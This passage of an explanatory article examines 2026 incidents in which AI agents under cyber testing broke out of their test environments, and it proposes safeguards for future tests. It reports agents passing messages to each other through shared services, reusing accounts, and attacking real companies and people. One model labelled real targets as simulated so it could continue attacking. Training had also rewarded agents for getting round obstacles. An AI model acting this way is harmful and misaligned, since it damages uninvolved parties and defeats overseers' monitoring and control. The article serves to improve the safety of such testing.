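Shared services also connected runs that the testers regarded as separate. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), but the runs are not independent observations because some built on earlier ones.

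Anthropic's instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to find, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. However, according to Country News, OpenAI says the prompt in AISI's test did forbid the ways its model used the internet, so the two accounts seem to conflict. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented its incidents.

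Later experiments by AISI make that less convincing. The researchers took the record of Mythos 5's attack on the software project and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often. It sometimes described an attack as harmful and then went ahead. Whenever it misjudged whether its targets were real, it labelled real ones as simulated, which allowed it to continue. Staff still need written limits to recognise a violation, but these limits cannot replace a barrier.

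Finally, the testers mostly looked at one run at a time, and often only afterwards. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of them, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for a 50 percent chance. A record of every outside address the test machines contacted would have revealed the problem much sooner. At OpenAI, a single transcript might show an agent creating oddly named folders, but testers would have to look across all the runs to see that other agents were reading them.

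### A plan for the failure of the test

A misuse test therefore needs a second scenario, in which the test environment fails. In the hospital example, suppose the developer builds a practice copy of the software maker's network and sets twenty agents to attack it. On Friday evening the agents are stuck. One of them finds that the server supplying their tools can also reach the internet, and leaves a note there for the others. By Saturday they are attacking a real company with almost the same name as the invented one.

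If each of the twenty agents tries one new target a minute, together they will make 600 attempts in half an hour and 10,800 in nine hours. It therefore matters a great deal how soon somebody stops them, and the developer can measure this beforehand. Staff could plant a harmless decoy outside the permitted area, have a scripted program access it on a Saturday, and time how long the shutdown takes.

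The developer would then write the precautions into the test plan:

| Part of the plan | What the developer settles before the first run |
|---|---|
| Network | A short list of permitted addresses, enforced by equipment that the agents cannot change |
| Shared services | A fresh copy for each run, deleted afterwards, with nowhere to leave messages |
| Invented names | A check that no fictional company, website or software package has a real counterpart |
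| Tasks | Proof that each one has a solution, or permission for the agent to report that it has none |
| Scope | A written list of what the agents may attack, and a ban on contacting real people |
| Monitoring | Live, across all runs together, with logs that the agents cannot edit |
| Stopping | Automatic, after any event on a fixed list |
| Notice | Named staff, contact details and a deadline |
| Restart | A senior manager's approval, after a test of the repaired barriers |

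The stopping rule should cover any contact with an address that is not on the list, any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other, and any failure of the monitoring. It should take effect without a decision by the person on call. On 27 June that person had to judge an unfamiliar event quickly and got it wrong, which could happen to anyone. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert is a big improvement, but it would still have allowed the 600 attempts.

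If false alarms stopped a 20-day test five times, for half a day each, the developer would lose two and a half days of an already short period before release. It could recover some of that time by investigating each false alarm and correcting the list. Loosening the rule halfway through the test would be riskier, because the pressure to do so is greatest close to release.

People harmed by a test never agreed to take part and may not know that anything has happened. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic told the companies on 27 July, three days after it found the incidents but at least 88 days after the earliest one, in April. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A sensible deadline would run from the first good evidence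 that a test involved an outside party, rather than from the end of the investigation. The first message needs to include only when the activity happened, which systems it touched and which passwords to change.

A developer should also test coordination deliberately. It could let agents in some groups message each other inside the sealed network, prevent agents in other groups from communicating, and compare how far each group gets with the hospital software. This would help measure the danger from criminals who build and refine groups of attacking agents, which OpenAI now expects companies to face soon. It would also give the monitoring staff examples of such cooperation.

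### Realistic tests and closed ones

Testers turn off filters, allow long runs and provide internet access to draw out a model's full ability. These conditions also made the tests dangerous, and the more capable the model, the more harm it can do under them. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

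Testers can achieve much of the realism without a live connection, however. An agent mostly needs the internet to read documentation and download tools, and testers can supply stored copies of both. If the scenario includes deceiving someone, paid role-players who know about the test can replace strangers. Testers can also have other AI models imitate the outside world, as AISI did in its simulation of GPT-6 Astra.

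A closed test will lose some accuracy. The developer could estimate how much by giving an older, weaker model a set of harmless tasks, once with the live internet and once with stored copies. If it solved 60 percent with the internet and 50 percent without, the developer might add about 10 points to the new model's score on the closed test. The correction would be rough because a stronger model may make better use of the internet. But it is better to release a model with slightly too many safeguards than to measure its ability exactly by testing it on somebody else's servers.

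A closed test may also look artificial, and a model may behave better if it recognises the test. The incidents suggest that mistaking a real environment for a test is just as important. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and behaved worse as a result. Testers cannot rely on a model to know whether it is in a test, so the barriers have to hold whatever the model believes.

### Pauses and new guidance

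OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July. It also temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months.

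Pausing tests is cautious only if releases are paused too. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while AISI's most demanding cyber tests were still suspended. AISI had examined the model beforehand in its simulation, but if a suspension lasted longer, developers might have to choose between delaying a release and going ahead with less outside evidence.

OpenAI has since blocked direct and indirect internet access in high-risk tests, and is extending automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning to all tasks that involve tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate knowing what to look for, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar event.

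On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), voluntary guidance that may later inform formal standards. In the guidance, AISI argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example. It involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a safety process that began when OpenAI prepared a model for release would never have covered it.

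Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. They advise developers to give agents only the access they need, plant decoys to reveal when an agent leaves its permitted area, and test the monitors by attacking them. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's term for such systems.) The agencies also want developers to report near misses voluntarily. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international format for these reports that records the agent's task, the boundary it crossed and how the operators contained it. With a shared record, AISI might have learned about OpenAI's message board before running its own exercise at the end of July.

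The Mitiga executive objects that the US document is written for laboratories and does little to help the companies that the laboratories' agents may affect. Those companies can at least keep their own logs, which an agent in another organization's test cannot easily rewrite. Australia's government has also issued guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs taught the models this behaviour and whether the planned fixes address it. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, testing has continued, and by 1 December AISI was again publishing results from a leading model with its safeguards switched off, this time GPT-6.2 Astra.
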